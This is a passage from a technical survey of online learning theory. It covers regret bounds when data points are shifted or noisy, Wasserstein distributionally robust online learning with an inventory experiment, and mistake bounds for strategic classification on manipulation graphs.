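Ashkezari's protocol requires the adversary to name an original after every prediction, but in many applications the learner never sees one. *Online Learning of Noisy Data* (Cesa-Bianchi, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2010) gives the example of a diagnostic system for CT scans. Developers might train the system on low-dose scans, which are noisier but which more people agree to because they involve less radiation. A patient with a suspected serious disease gets a standard scan, so the system has to work on clean images after learning only from noisy ones.

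In each round, the learner commits to a decision w_t and the adversary picks an original x_t. The learner incurs a loss ℓ(w_t, x_t) but sees only the shifted point z_t. The loss may also depend on a label, which the learner does see.

### A bound for losses that change gradually

Suppose the loss is G-Lipschitz in the data point, meaning that |ℓ(w, x) − ℓ(w, z)| ≤ Gρ(x, z) for every decision w. Write S for the total shift, the sum of all the distances ρ(x_t, z_t). The learner's total loss on the originals is then at most GS more than its total loss on the shown points. The comparator's total loss on the originals is at most GS less than the smallest total loss of any fixed decision on the shown points. Together these give

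regret on the originals ≤ regret on the shown points + 2GS.

The learner can run any online algorithm on the shown points without knowing S. For example, if the decisions and data are numbers in [0,1] and the loss is |w − x|, the learner can use online gradient descent, which moves w_t a small step towards each number shown. Its regret on the shown points is at most √T, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. If no shift exceeds 0.001, then S is at most 10, and the regret on the originals is at most 120. Shifts of up to 0.01 raise the bound to 300. The bound depends only on the total shift, so ten shifts across the whole interval add as much to it as 10,000 shifts of 0.001.

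The same argument works for distributions. Suppose the original in round t has distribution P_t and the shown point has distribution P′_t, both fixed in advance. If we pair the two points so that their average distance is W(P_t, P′_t), the expected losses of any decision under the two distributions differ by at most G times this distance. The bound then holds for the oblivious regret, with the sum of the Wasserstein distances in place of S.

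### Why the cost is linear in the shift

No learner can avoid a cost proportional to the total shift. Take the loss |w − x| on the line, and let the adversary show 0 in every round. The originals are either all +γ or all −γ. The learner sees the same zeros in both cases, so it makes the same decisions. For any w,

|w − γ| + |w + γ| ≥ 2γ,

so the learner pays at least γT in one of the two cases, while the best fixed decision pays nothing. With γ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the regret is at least 100.

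Here S = γT and G = 1, so this lower bound is GS, half the 2GS in the upper bound. A learner that always chooses 0 pays exactly γT, so the factor of 2 isn't needed in this example. In other spaces it is. Suppose there are N possible originals, each at distance γ from the shown point and 2γ from one another, and N decisions. Decision j loses 1/2 − Gγ at original j, 1/2 at the shown point and 1/2 + Gγ at every other original. The adversary picks one original at random before the game and uses it in every round. The learner has a 1/N chance of choosing the right decision each time and otherwise loses 2Gγ more than the comparator. Its expected regret is

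2GS(1 − 1/N),

which approaches 2GS as N grows.

A similar linear term appears when the learner's feedback is corrupted. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, give the learner wrong gradients and make no assumption about the cause, which could be a shifted data point. Their learner may choose any vector, and its regret against a vector u is of order

‖u‖G(√T + k),

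where G now bounds the length of the true gradients and k measures the total corruption. If the learner does not know G, the regret grows by a further term of order (‖u‖² + G²)k. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) treats a learner that sees only the reward of the action it chose. An adversary can change these rewards by a total of C. In d dimensions the regret is of order d√T + d^{3/2}C, up to logarithms. Both results concern corrupted feedback in general, not shifted points. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues mention an older result about the points themselves, by Littlestone in 1991. It bounds the mistakes of his Winnow algorithm when an adversary alters the coordinates of the points, and the bound depends on the sum of all the alterations.

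### Why 0–1 loss has no such bound

The stability argument does not apply to 0–1 loss, which is not Lipschitz. Suppose the learner must label the shown point, and the adversary shows the same z in every round. A fair coin flip in each round decides whether the original is z − γ with label 0 or z + γ with label 1. The learner errs T/2 times on average, while the threshold at z labels every original correctly, so the learner's expected regret is T/2 however small γ is. Revealing the originals after each round would not help, because the shown point contains no information about the next label.

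The same stream causes little regret against robust comparators, which must be right on all shifts of up to γ. A threshold above z gives the wrong label to some shift of z + γ, and a threshold at or below z gives the wrong label to some shift of z − γ. Every threshold fixed in advance is therefore wrong in at least T/2 rounds on average, as many as the learner, so the oblivious regret is zero. The adaptive regret is about 0.4√T, as it was for the rules "always 0" and "always 1".

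One might hope to save 0–1 loss by letting the learner commit to a threshold and pay for its errors on the originals, as in the CT example. This fails too. Again the adversary always shows z and tosses a fair coin for the label. There are two possible cases:

- The originals are z − γ for label 0 and z for label 1. Only thresholds in (z − γ, z] are always right.
- The originals are z for label 0 and z + γ for label 1. Only thresholds in (z, z + γ] are always right.

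The learner sees the same data in both cases. Any threshold that is always right in one case errs half the time in the other, and every other threshold errs half the time in both. So in at least one case the learner makes at least T/4 errors on average, while some threshold makes none.

A Wasserstein budget does not help either, as the binary search with gathered mass showed. One remedy is to smooth the rules so that each outputs 1 with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over an interval of width b around its cut-off. Its expected 0–1 loss is then 1/b-Lipschitz, and shifts of up to γ add at most 2γT/b to the regret. With γ = 0.001 and b = 0.1, that bound is 200 errors in 10,000 rounds. However, smoothing weakens the comparator, because a smoothed rule also errs on correctly labelled points near its cut-off.

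### Learning from noisy copies

The linear lower bound depends on shifts that all point the same way. If the shifts are random and average out to zero, a learner can do much better. This is the setting of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, who developed it in the longer paper already mentioned and in *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (2010). In each round:

1. The learner commits to a vector w_t, which predicts the number ⟨w_t, x⟩ for a point x.
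2. The adversary picks an original x_t, its label y_t and a noise distribution with mean zero and bounded variance. The distribution may change from round to round, and the learner need not know it.
3. The learner sees the label, possibly with noise of its own, and one or more noisy copies of x_t, each with fresh noise. It never sees x_t, but its loss depends on x_t.

In the model of Rakhlin and colleagues, noise helped the learner because the comparator also had to classify the noisy points. Here noise only hides the data. Binary search is not a danger because the loss is convex in w.

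With squared loss, treating the noisy points as the originals causes a systematic error. Suppose every original is the number 1 with label 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The best fit to the noisy points is w = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, while the best fit to the originals is w = 1. A learner that settles on 0.8 loses 0.04 per round on the originals, or 400 over 10,000 rounds. The stability bound does not rule this out, because the total shift also grows in proportion to T.

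Gradient descent shows where the error comes from. The gradient of the squared loss at w is 2(⟨w, x⟩ − y)x. If we replace x by a noisy copy x̃, the copy appears twice in this expression, and the average becomes

2(⟨w, x⟩ − y)x + 2Σw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The extra term pulls w towards zero. Gradient descent would still work with random vectors in place of the gradients, provided that they have the right average and bounded variance, so the learner only has to remove this term.

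If it can obtain two independent copies, x̃ and x̃′, it uses 2(⟨w, x̃⟩ − y)x̃′. The noise in one copy is independent of the noise in the other, so the average is the true gradient. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the regret on the originals is then at most

B√(VT), with V = 4(B²M² + Y²)M².

Here B is the largest length allowed for w, and M² and Y² bound the average squared size of the noisy points and labels. In the example, B = 1, M² = 1.25 and Y² = 1, so the regret is at most 335 over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds the bound is about 3,350, while a learner stuck at 0.8 would lose 40,000.

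One copy is enough if the learner knows Σ, because it can subtract the extra term. The paper gives this correction as Σw, but it should be 2Σw by the calculation above. A learner might know Σ when the noise was added on purpose, for example to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset.

With one copy and unknown noise, learning is impossible for almost every reasonable loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this with a stream in which the learner sees 3 or −1 with equal probability, always with label 1. Either these numbers are the originals and there is no noise, or every original is 1 and the noise is +2 or −2. A single copy can't distinguish the two cases. For squared loss the best decision is w = 0.2 without noise and w = 1 with it, and the extra losses per round of any other w are

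5(w − 0.2)² without noise and (w − 1)² with noise.

The two are equal, at about 0.306, when w ≈ 0.447. So every learner has expected regret of at least about 3,056 over 10,000 rounds in one of the cases. With two copies, a learner can quickly tell the cases apart, because the copies always agree in the case without noise and disagree half the time in the other.

### Other losses and the number of copies

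For other losses the gradient contains a nonlinear function f of ⟨w, x⟩, and the average of f over noisy copies is generally not its value at the original. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues solve this with a little-known technique from the early 1960s that uses a random number of copies. Suppose f is a power series, f(u) = a_0 + a_1u + a_2u² + …, and fix a number p > 1. The learner draws N with probability

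P(N = n) = (p − 1)/p^{n+1},

computes u_i = ⟨w, x̃_i⟩ for N independent copies, and uses the estimate

a_N · (p^{N+1}/(p − 1)) · u_1u_2⋯u_N.

The factor in front cancels the probability of drawing N. Since the copies are independent, the average of the product u_1⋯u_n is ⟨w, x⟩^n. Summing over n gives exactly f(⟨w, x⟩). With p = 2, the estimate needs one copy on average, and it needs ten or more with probability 1/1,024. A larger p requires fewer copies but increases the variance of the estimate.

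The technique extends to kernel methods, which fit linear rules after a nonlinear transformation of the points. For example, a transformation that lists all products of two coordinates turns zero-mean noise into biased noise. Taking one coordinate of each product from x̃ and the other from x̃′ removes the bias. For kernels based on inner products, the complete algorithm needs p/(p − 1)² copies per round on average, which is two for p = 2. Gaussian kernels need three times as many. In both cases the regret is of order √T, but the running time grows like T³.

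If the noise is Gaussian and the learner knows its covariance, two noisy copies of each data point are enough for squared loss with a Gaussian kernel. Averaging over the noise widens the kernel by a known amount, so the learner starts with a narrower kernel that has the right width after averaging.

All of this requires a smooth loss. The derivative of the hinge loss jumps, so no estimate from noisy copies can have the right average for every noise distribution. A smoothed hinge loss works, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the regret guarantee worsens as the smoothed version approaches the original, so they obtain no useful bound for the hinge loss itself.

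### Decisions that withstand a Wasserstein ball

Sometimes the training data are sound but conditions may change before the decision is used. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, look for a decision that does well under every distribution near the one that produced the data. Their stream is not adversarial. The points z_1, …, z_T are independent draws from an unknown distribution Q, and the adversary enters only through the distribution P on which a decision has to perform. The worst-case loss of a decision w is

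R(w) = max E_P[ℓ(w, z)] over all P with W_p(P, Q)^p ≤ b.

Here W_p is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance that mass travels. For p = 1 it is the usual Wasserstein distance. For p = 2, a budget of b = 0.01 allows a root-mean-square shift of 0.1, not 0.01.

Robustness changes the best decision only if some decisions are more sensitive to shifts than others. For the loss |w − z| on the whole line and p = 1, a budget of b raises the worst-case loss of every decision by exactly b, so the median of Q is still the best choice. In the inventory problem below, sensitivity does vary, because a large order loses more than a small one when demand falls.

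The usual approach would solve the whole optimization problem again after each new data point. Chen and colleagues take one step instead. Let Q_t be the empirical distribution, which gives equal weight to each of the first t points. In round t:

1. An oracle finds a distribution P_t within the budget around Q_t that makes the expected loss of the current decision w_t as large as possible, up to an error δ.
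2. The learner computes a gradient of the expected loss under P_t and moves w_t a step of size η_t in the opposite direction. If this leads outside the allowed set, it takes the nearest allowed decision as w_{t+1}.

After T rounds the algorithm returns the average decision w̄. The analysis assumes that the allowed decisions form a bounded convex set and that the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions, each convex in the decision and concave in the data point.

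### How the error splits

The gap R(w̄) − R(w*) measures how much worse the average decision is than the best one, w*. Let R_t be the worst-case loss with Q_t in place of Q. Since R is convex, the gap is at most the average of R(w_t) − R(w*) over all rounds, and each of these differences splits into

[R_t(w_t) − R_t(w*)] + [R(w_t) − R_t(w_t)] + [R_t(w*) − R(w*)].

The oracle's distribution P_t nearly attains R_t(w_t), so the first bracket is at most the excess loss of w_t over w* under P_t, plus δ. Averaged over the rounds, this excess loss is gradient descent's regret per round, which is at most 3AD/(2√T), where D is the diameter of the decision set and A bounds how fast the loss changes with the decision.

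The other two brackets measure the effect of moving the centre of the ball from Q to Q_t. For p = 1 we can write the worst-case loss with a price λ per unit of distance:

R(w) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λb + E_Q[ max over z′ of (ℓ(w, z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖) ] }.

The expression inside the expectation is λ-Lipschitz in z. If the loss is G-Lipschitz, prices above G are never needed, because at λ = G the adversary already gains nothing by moving a point. Replacing Q by Q_t therefore changes R(w) by at most G·W(Q_t, Q), and the gap is at most

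3AD/(2√T) + (2G/T) Σ_t W(Q_t, Q) + δ.

The middle term has the same form as the cost in the stability bound, but here the shift is the sampling error, the distance between the data so far and the distribution that produced them. The bound doesn't contain b, so the learner can keep the budget fixed as T grows. Chen and colleagues also prove a refined bound in which G only has to bound the sensitivity of the loss at the best decision w*. This refinement adds a term of order AD√(ln(2T/τ)/T), where τ is the allowed probability of failure. They also prove a version for p > 1.

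The simpler bound also covers shifted data. If each shown point lies within γ of an original drawn from Q, the empirical distribution of the shown points is within γ of that of the originals. The gap then grows by at most 2Gγ, even if an adversary chooses the shifts after seeing all the originals. If a learner knows γ and sets b = γ, the ball around the shown points contains the empirical distribution of the hidden originals, so the worst-case loss is at least the average loss on them.

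### The rate and the dimension of the data

How fast the gap shrinks depends mainly on how fast Q_t approaches Q. In m dimensions, if large values are sufficiently rare under Q, Chen and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − τ the gap is at most of order

(ln(T/τ)/T)^r, with r = min(1/m, 1/(2p)),

for p ≠ m/2. The next table ignores the logarithm and shows how many times more data the learner needs to halve this bound.

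| Dimension of the data | Rate for p = 1 | Data needed to halve it | Rate for p = 2 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^{−1/2} | 4 times | T^{−1/4} | 16 times |
| 3 | T^{−1/3} | 8 times | T^{−1/4} | 16 times |
| 10 | T^{−1/10} | 1,024 times | T^{−1/10} | 1,024 times |
| 20 | T^{−1/20} | about 1 million times | T^{−1/20} | about 1 million times |

The guarantee is therefore of little practical use when the data are high-dimensional, because so many points are needed to approximate Q in Wasserstein distance. The use of single gradient steps is not the cause. According to Chen and colleagues, the rate is consistent with known results for methods that solve the full problem on all the data. The dimension of the decision affects only the constants.

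### Ordering stock under uncertain demand

Chen and colleagues test the algorithm on an inventory problem. A shop orders a quantity w between 0 and 1 before it learns a demand index z, also between 0 and 1. Customers want z² units, each unit sold brings in 4, and the order costs w + w². The loss is the negative profit,

ℓ(w, z) = w + w² − 4 min(w, z²).

The experiments use p = 2 and b = 0.01 and compare the robust learner with online ERM, which minimizes the average loss on past data.

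In the synthetic test, the demand index takes the values 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95 with probabilities 0.1, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05. This case is simple enough to solve exactly with the price formula, which uses the squared distance instead of the distance when p = 2. The table shows the two best orders.

| Aim | Order | Mean profit | Worst-case expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mean profit | 0.423 | 0.725 | 0.403 |
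| Largest worst-case profit | 0.317 | 0.634 | 0.457 |

The robust order gives up about 13% of the mean profit and raises the worst-case profit by about 13%.

Over 200 synthetic streams of 10,000 points each, the robust learner's mean gap fell from 0.026 after 10 points to 0.00000554 at the end. It was slightly larger than the gap of a method that solves the full robust problem on all the data. ERM's gap does not shrink to zero, because ERM approaches an order quantity of 0.423, whose worst-case profit is about 0.054 below the best.

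The robust learner's gap shrank by a factor of about 4,700 while the data grew by a factor of 1,000. The theorem's rate of T^{−1/4} would give a factor of less than 6. The guarantee has to cover every distribution with rare large values, but the distribution in this experiment has only five possible values, so the result provides little evidence about how tight the rate is in harder cases.

The robust learner processed a stream in 0.0225 seconds, while repeatedly solving the full robust problem took 0.5865 seconds. Online ERM took 0.00368 seconds, so robustness made the online method about six times slower.

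The other test uses daily bike-rental counts from 2012, divided by 10,000 to give the demand index. The learners saw the 274 days from January to September in calendar order, and the 92 days from October to December served as Q. These data don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because rentals depend on the season and the learners never sampled from Q. From the 13th day onwards, the robust learner still had the higher worst-case profit, measured with the budget it used in training. Its mean profit was at times up to 18.4% lower than ERM's, but by the end of September the difference was small (0.485 against 0.497). Its worst-case profit was then 0.309, against 0.194 for ERM.

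## People who change their features along a graph of possible changes

Strategic classification deals with strategic agents, who change their features to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant may open a second credit card because the bank prefers people with two. This changes the data the bank sees, but not the applicant's ability to repay.

In a manipulation graph, the nodes are feature values, and an arrow from x to z means that an agent with value x can change it to z. The allowed-shift set U(x) therefore consists of x and every value that an arrow from x leads to. Δ is the largest number of arrows that leave any node. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, covers both these graphs and models in which agents move a bounded distance in continuous space, which are the subject of the next section.

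### The protocol and the agent's motive

In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) study a game in which the learner should accept agents with label 1 and reject agents with label 0.

1. The learner announces a classifier h_t, which need not belong to H.
2. The adversary picks an agent with original value x_t and label y_t.
3. If h_t rejects x_t but accepts some other value in U(x_t), the agent moves to such a value z_t. Otherwise the agent stays, and z_t = x_t.
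4. The learner sees z_t and y_t, and it errs if h_t(z_t) differs from y_t.

The regret calculation counts the errors each rule in H would have made if the agents had responded to that rule. On an agent with label 0, a rule errs if it accepts any value in U(x_t), which is the robust loss. On an agent with label 1, it errs only if it rejects every value in U(x_t), because the agent looks for a value the rule accepts, whereas an adversary would choose one it rejects. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that moves therefore harm the learner only when the label is 0.

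The learner finds out more from a wrong rejection than from a wrong acceptance. A rejected agent has not moved, so z_t is its original value, and a rule without errors must accept at least one value in U(z_t). After a wrong acceptance, the agent may have come from any value with an arrow to z_t, so the learner knows only that a rule without errors must reject z_t.

### A star with one right leaf

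Suppose the graph is a star with a centre and Δ leaves. An agent at the centre can move to any leaf, and an agent at a leaf can move only to the centre. H contains one rule for each leaf, which accepts that leaf and rejects every other value. One of these rules makes no errors, and the learner has to find the leaf it accepts, which we call the right leaf. Agents at the right leaf have label 1, and agents at the other leaves have label 0. Agents at the centre have label 1 because they can move to the right leaf.

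Without moves, this class is easy. The halving algorithm, which follows the majority of the remaining rules, makes at most six errors on any class of 100 rules. On this class it makes at most one, because an error reveals the right leaf. With moves, the adversary has an answer to every classifier that a deterministic learner can announce:

| The learner accepts | The adversary sends an agent at | Label | The learner sees | Rules ruled out |
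|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The centre | 1 | The centre | None |
| Only the centre | A wrong leaf | 0 | The centre | None |
| Some leaves but not the centre | One of those leaves | 0 | That leaf | At most one |
| Everything | A wrong leaf | 0 | That leaf | At most one |

The learner makes an error in every row. In the first row, all the rules would have accepted the agent, so the error eliminates none of them. In the second, the agent has moved to the centre, and the learner cannot tell which leaf it came from. If the learner accepts the centre and some of the leaves, an agent from a wrong leaf again causes an error that eliminates at most one rule.

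The adversary can therefore force Δ − 1 errors before only one rule is left, or 99 for Δ = 100. A learner that rejects the centre and accepts every leaf it has not yet ruled out makes no more errors than this. Showing the learner each agent's original features after the round would not help, since each agent in the table contradicts at most one rule.

On the star, Halving can err in every round. Only one rule accepts any given leaf, so the majority rejects everything, and the adversary can keep sending agents at the centre, whom every rule in H would have classified correctly. The learner could instead let the rules vote on which agents they would end up accepting, but all of them would accept agents at the centre. The learner would then accept only the centre, and the adversary could use the second row forever.

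### A vote that favours acceptance

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang repair halving by lowering the threshold for acceptance. Their learner accepts a value if at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it. On a realizable stream, every error then rules out at least that share of the rules:

- After a wrong acceptance at z_t, the learner discards all rules that accept z_t. They make up at least a share 1/(Δ + 2), and the rule without errors is not among them.
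- After a wrong rejection at z_t, the learner knows that it rejected every value in U(z_t). There are at most Δ + 1 such values, and for each of them less than a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules accept it. More than a share 1/(Δ + 2) therefore reject them all. The learner discards these rules, and again the rule without errors survives.

With N rules in H, the number of errors is at most

(Δ + 2) ln N.

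For the star with 100 leaves this is 469, but the algorithm makes at most 99 errors there because it accepts every remaining leaf and rejects the centre.

For arbitrary labels, the learner multiplies a rule's weight by 1/e when it detects an error, instead of discarding the rule. It may miss some of a rule's errors because it does not know the originals, but it never penalizes a rule that was right. If the best rule makes OPT errors, the learner makes at most

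e(Δ + 2)(ln N + OPT).

With Δ = 100, N = 100 and OPT = 10, the bound is about 4,050.

No deterministic learner can avoid the factor Δ. On the star, the adversary can keep playing as in the table for all T rounds. The learner then errs in every round, but at most one of the Δ rules would have erred in each, so the best rule errs at most T/Δ times. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 100, the learner makes 10,000 errors and the best rule makes at most 100. Without moves, the weighted majority algorithm's error bound multiplies the best rule's errors only by a constant.

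### When the learner sees the original first

The bound (Δ + 2) ln N is infinite when the class H is infinite. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) replaces ln N with the Littlestone dimension L of H. It also shows that the result depends strongly on when the learner sees the original data point. For example, a lender may learn an applicant's income during an enquiry about mortgage rates, before it commits to a rule.

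On the star, this reduces the number of errors from 99 to one. The learner accepts the centre if the agent is there. If the agent is at a leaf, the learner rejects everything, and an error reveals the right leaf.

For general classes, the learner runs weighted copies of Littlestone's algorithm, starting with one:

- After a wrong acceptance, every copy that would also have accepted takes the value it accepted as an example with label 0, and the learner halves its weight.
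- After a wrong rejection, some value within the agent's reach deserves label 1, but the learner does not know which. Each copy that rejects all these values splits into one copy per value, and each new copy takes a different value as an example with label 1. The new copies share half the old weight equally.

One copy always receives correct examples, so it makes at most L mistakes. Each of these mistakes divides its weight by at most 2(Δ + 1).

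If the learner sees x_t first, it looks at how much weight belongs to copies that accept something in U(x_t). If this is at least half, it accepts x_t alone, and otherwise it rejects everything. Every error then removes at least a quarter of the total weight, so the number of errors is at most

L ln(2(Δ + 1)) / ln(4/3),

or 18 for L = 1 and Δ = 100.

If the learner does not see x_t first, it must announce one classifier that works for all possible agents. It accepts a value if copies with a share of at least 1/(2(Δ + 1)) of the weight accept it. A wrong acceptance may then remove only a share 1/(4(Δ + 1)) of the total weight, and the bound grows to

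4(Δ + 1)L ln(2(Δ + 1)),

or about 2,140 for the same values. Independent copies of the star give a lower bound of L(Δ − 1) for deterministic learners, so the upper bound is optimal up to a constant and a factor of ln Δ.

Even a learner that sees each agent's original features first can be forced to make about L log₂ Δ errors. For example, the graph could consist of seven stars with 128 leaves each, numbered 0 to 127, where agents can move from the centre of a star to its leaves. Rule j accepts leaf j of star i if the i-th binary digit of j is 1, and rejects everything else. This class has Littlestone dimension 1, because a leaf with label 1 reveals j. An agent at the centre of star i can reach an accepted leaf only if the i-th digit of j is 1, so its label is that digit. The adversary can present agents at the seven centres one by one and choose each digit to contradict the learner's prediction,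 which forces seven errors.

The timing makes no such difference when the agents are drawn independently from one distribution and errors during training do not count. The learner can then accept everyone while it collects data, so nobody moves and it sees everyone's original features. Cohen and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows only by a factor of order ln Δ, apart from a logarithm of the VC dimension. In the online setting, the learner may make an error in each round in which it accepts everyone.

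### The strategic Littlestone dimension

Learning can be easy even when the degree Δ is very large. Suppose every value can change into every other. A rule that accepts at least one value then accepts everyone, because they can all change to that value. The learner can therefore reject everyone until its first error and accept everyone afterwards. It makes at most one error, even if H contains every function and Δ is infinite.

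Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, found the exact mistake bound for every class and graph. They use a tree in which each node holds a value x and has one branch for every error that an agent at x could cause:

- a wrong rejection at x
- for each v in U(x), a wrong acceptance at v.

A node can therefore have up to Δ + 2 branches. The adversarial Littlestone dimension uses trees with only two branches per node, because in that model the learner sees the shifted point before it predicts.

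H shatters the tree if, for every path, some rule in H fits all the errors along it. A rule fits a wrong rejection at x if it accepts some value in U(x). It fits a wrong acceptance at v if there is a value u such that v is in U(u) and the rule rejects all of U(u), so that an agent with label 0 could have reached v from u. This u can differ from the x at the node, because the learner never sees the original value and the adversary can choose it at the end of the game. The strategic Littlestone dimension S is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters.

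The adversary can force S errors on any deterministic learner. At each node x, it checks whether the learner's classifier accepts some v in U(x). If so, it follows the branch for a wrong acceptance at v; otherwise, it follows the branch for a wrong rejection. At the end of the path, some rule fits all the errors, and the adversary picks original features that agree with this rule.

The learner can match this bound. It keeps the set V of rules that fit all its errors so far and accepts a value v exactly when a wrong acceptance at v would lower the dimension of V, so every wrong acceptance lowers the dimension. Every wrong rejection lowers it too. Suppose a wrong rejection at x left the dimension at its current value d. The learner rejected all of U(x), so a wrong acceptance at any of these values would not have lowered the dimension either. Every possible error at x would then leave a shattered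 tree of depth d, which is impossible by Littlestone's argument about joining trees.

On the star, wrongly accepting a remaining leaf rules out one rule, but wrongly accepting the centre rules out none. The algorithm therefore accepts the remaining leaves and rejects the centre, and the dimension is Δ − 1.

For arbitrary labels, Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang run the biased weighted vote on copies of this algorithm. Each copy has a preset list of at most S rounds in which it updates, as in the method for shifted inputs with arbitrary labels. But a copy also needs to know where the agent came from, so its list includes a guess for each of these rounds. If at most Δ′ arrows lead into any node, the number of errors is at most of order

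Δ · OPT + ΔS(ln T + ln Δ′).

For example, if Δ = Δ′ = 10, S = 5 and OPT = 100, the full bound, including constants, is about 6,000 errors over a million rounds. Deterministic learners cannot avoid the first term on some graphs, but the paper leaves open whether the second term needs the factor Δ.

### Announcing or hiding the random choice

A learner can also draw its classifier at random. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang compare two versions, and in both the adversary knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. In the first, the agent also knows only the probabilities, and moves to the reachable value most likely to be accepted. In the second, the learner announces the classifier it drew, and the agent responds to it.

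Suppose the learner draws one of the 100 rules on the star with equal probability. If it hides the rule, it accepts each leaf with a 1% chance, so an agent at the centre, who deserves acceptance, is rejected 99% of the time. If it announces the rule, the same agent moves to the accepted leaf and is always accepted. An agent at a wrong leaf is accepted 1% of the time in either case.

With a hidden draw, the adversary can cause an error with probability at least 1/2 in every round on the star:

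- If the centre's chance of acceptance is at least 1/2, it sends an agent at a leaf with label 0.
- If only some leaf's chance is that high, it sends an agent at that leaf with label 0.
- If no value's chance is that high, it sends an agent at the centre with label 1.

At most one rule errs in each round, so over 10,000 rounds with Δ = 100, the best rule makes at most 100 errors, while the learner makes at least 5,000 on average. Hiding the draw therefore avoids at most half the errors that a deterministic learner makes on this stream. If moves carry a penalty that agents weigh against their chances, a similar argument gives a lower bound of Δ/4 times the best rule's errors.

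On a realizable stream for the star, the announced draw does much better than a deterministic learner. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang let the learner draw from the leaves not yet ruled out and prove an error bound of order log Δ. When k leaves remain, an agent at a wrong leaf causes an error with probability 1/k, and its label rules out that leaf whichever one the learner drew. With 100 leaves at the start, these probabilities add up to at most 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. Agents at the right leaf add at most one error, because the first such agent reveals the leaf. The learner therefore makes at most about 5.2 errors on average, compared with 99 for a deterministic learner.

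### Accepting everyone to see the originals

With an announced draw, sublinear regret is possible for every finite class and every graph. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang divide the game into K blocks. In one random round of each block, the learner accepts everyone, so the agent does not move. The learner can then calculate every rule's loss on that agent, which is on average the rule's loss per round over the block. In the other rounds, it draws rules with the probabilities that Hedge gives after the earlier blocks. Against an oblivious adversary,

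regret ≤ K + (T/K)√((K/2) ln N),

where the first term allows one error for each round in which the learner accepts everyone. For T = 10,000 and N = 100, the best choice is about 390 blocks, with regret of at most about 1,160. An adaptive adversary could recognize the rounds in which everyone gets in, and the known bounds for that case were much weaker until 2026. The table omits constants and uses T = 1,000,000 and N = 100.

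| Learner | Adversary | Regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, which uses only the announced rule's loss | Adaptive | √(TN ln N) | 21,500 |
| Blocks | Oblivious | T^{2/3}(ln N)^{1/3} | 16,600 |
| Extension of the block method | Adaptive | T^{3/4}(ln(TN))^{1/4} | 65,500 |
| Hutton and colleagues | Adaptive | √(T ln N) | 2,100 |

The last rate is the same as for Hedge without strategic agents, so it is optimal. It requires an improper learner. A proper one can accept everyone only if H contains such a rule, and Hutton and colleagues prove that for some classes its regret is at least of order

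min( √(T ln N) + N, √(TN ln N) ).

In their algorithm for realizable streams, the benefit of accepting everyone can make up for the mistakes it causes. In each round, the learner accepts everyone with probability p. Otherwise, it announces a random rule from V, the set of rules not yet eliminated. It updates V only after rounds in which it accepted everyone.

Suppose a share δ_t of the rules in V would err on the agent in round t. A random rule from V errs with probability δ_t. If the learner accepts everyone instead, it can discard that share of V, which lowers ln|V| by at least δ_t. Since ln|V| starts at ln N and never falls below 0, the shares δ_t add up to at most (ln N)/p on average. The rounds in which the learner accepts everyone add at most pT errors. With p = √(ln N / T), the expected total is at most

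pT + (ln N)/p = 2√(T ln N).

On a star with 10,000 leaves, a deterministic learner can err in 9,999 of 10,000 rounds, while this bound is about 607.

Randomization does not always help in long games. Hutton and colleagues prove that on some graphs every learner, randomized or not, makes at least on the order of min(√(TL), LΔ) mistakes. Once T exceeds LΔ², this bound is LΔ, the same order as the deterministic lower bound. The next table compares the orders of the mistake bounds on realizable streams. The lower bounds hold for particular classes and graphs.

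| When the learner sees the agent's data | Learner | Upper bound | Lower bound | Star with Δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original before it announces a classifier | Deterministic | L ln Δ | L ln Δ | 1 |
| Only after the agent has responded | Deterministic | LΔ ln Δ | LΔ | 99 |
| Only after the agent has responded | Random, with the draw announced | min(√(TL ln Δ), LΔ ln Δ) | min(√(TL), LΔ) | about 5 |

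### Unknown graphs

A bank may not know exactly which changes applicants can make to their data. It can still use the biased vote as long as its graph contains all the true arrows, even if it also contains false ones. After wrongly rejecting an applicant, the bank ignores any neighbour in its graph that it would have accepted, because the applicant would have moved there if they could. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang show that the earlier bound then holds with the degree of the bank's graph in place of that of the true graph.

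If the learner knows only that the true graph is one of K candidates, the timing again matters. Cohen and colleagues first assume that it sees x_t before announcing a classifier and z_t afterwards. For values that at most half of the remaining graphs allow the agent to reach, the learner announces acceptance. If the agent moves to one of these and causes an error, the learner can discard at least half of the graphs. For the other values it uses the earlier algorithm. On realizable streams, it makes errors of order at most

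LΔ ln Δ + ln K,

and they prove that a term of order ln K/ln ln K is unavoidable for deterministic learners.

If the learner sees both x_t and z_t only after announcing a classifier, an adversary can choose K candidate graphs and K rules that force any deterministic learner to make K − 1 errors. A learner can do just as well without using the graphs by announcing one rule from H until it errs, then moving on to the next. On a realizable stream, this learner makes at most N − 1 errors, where N is the number of rules in H.

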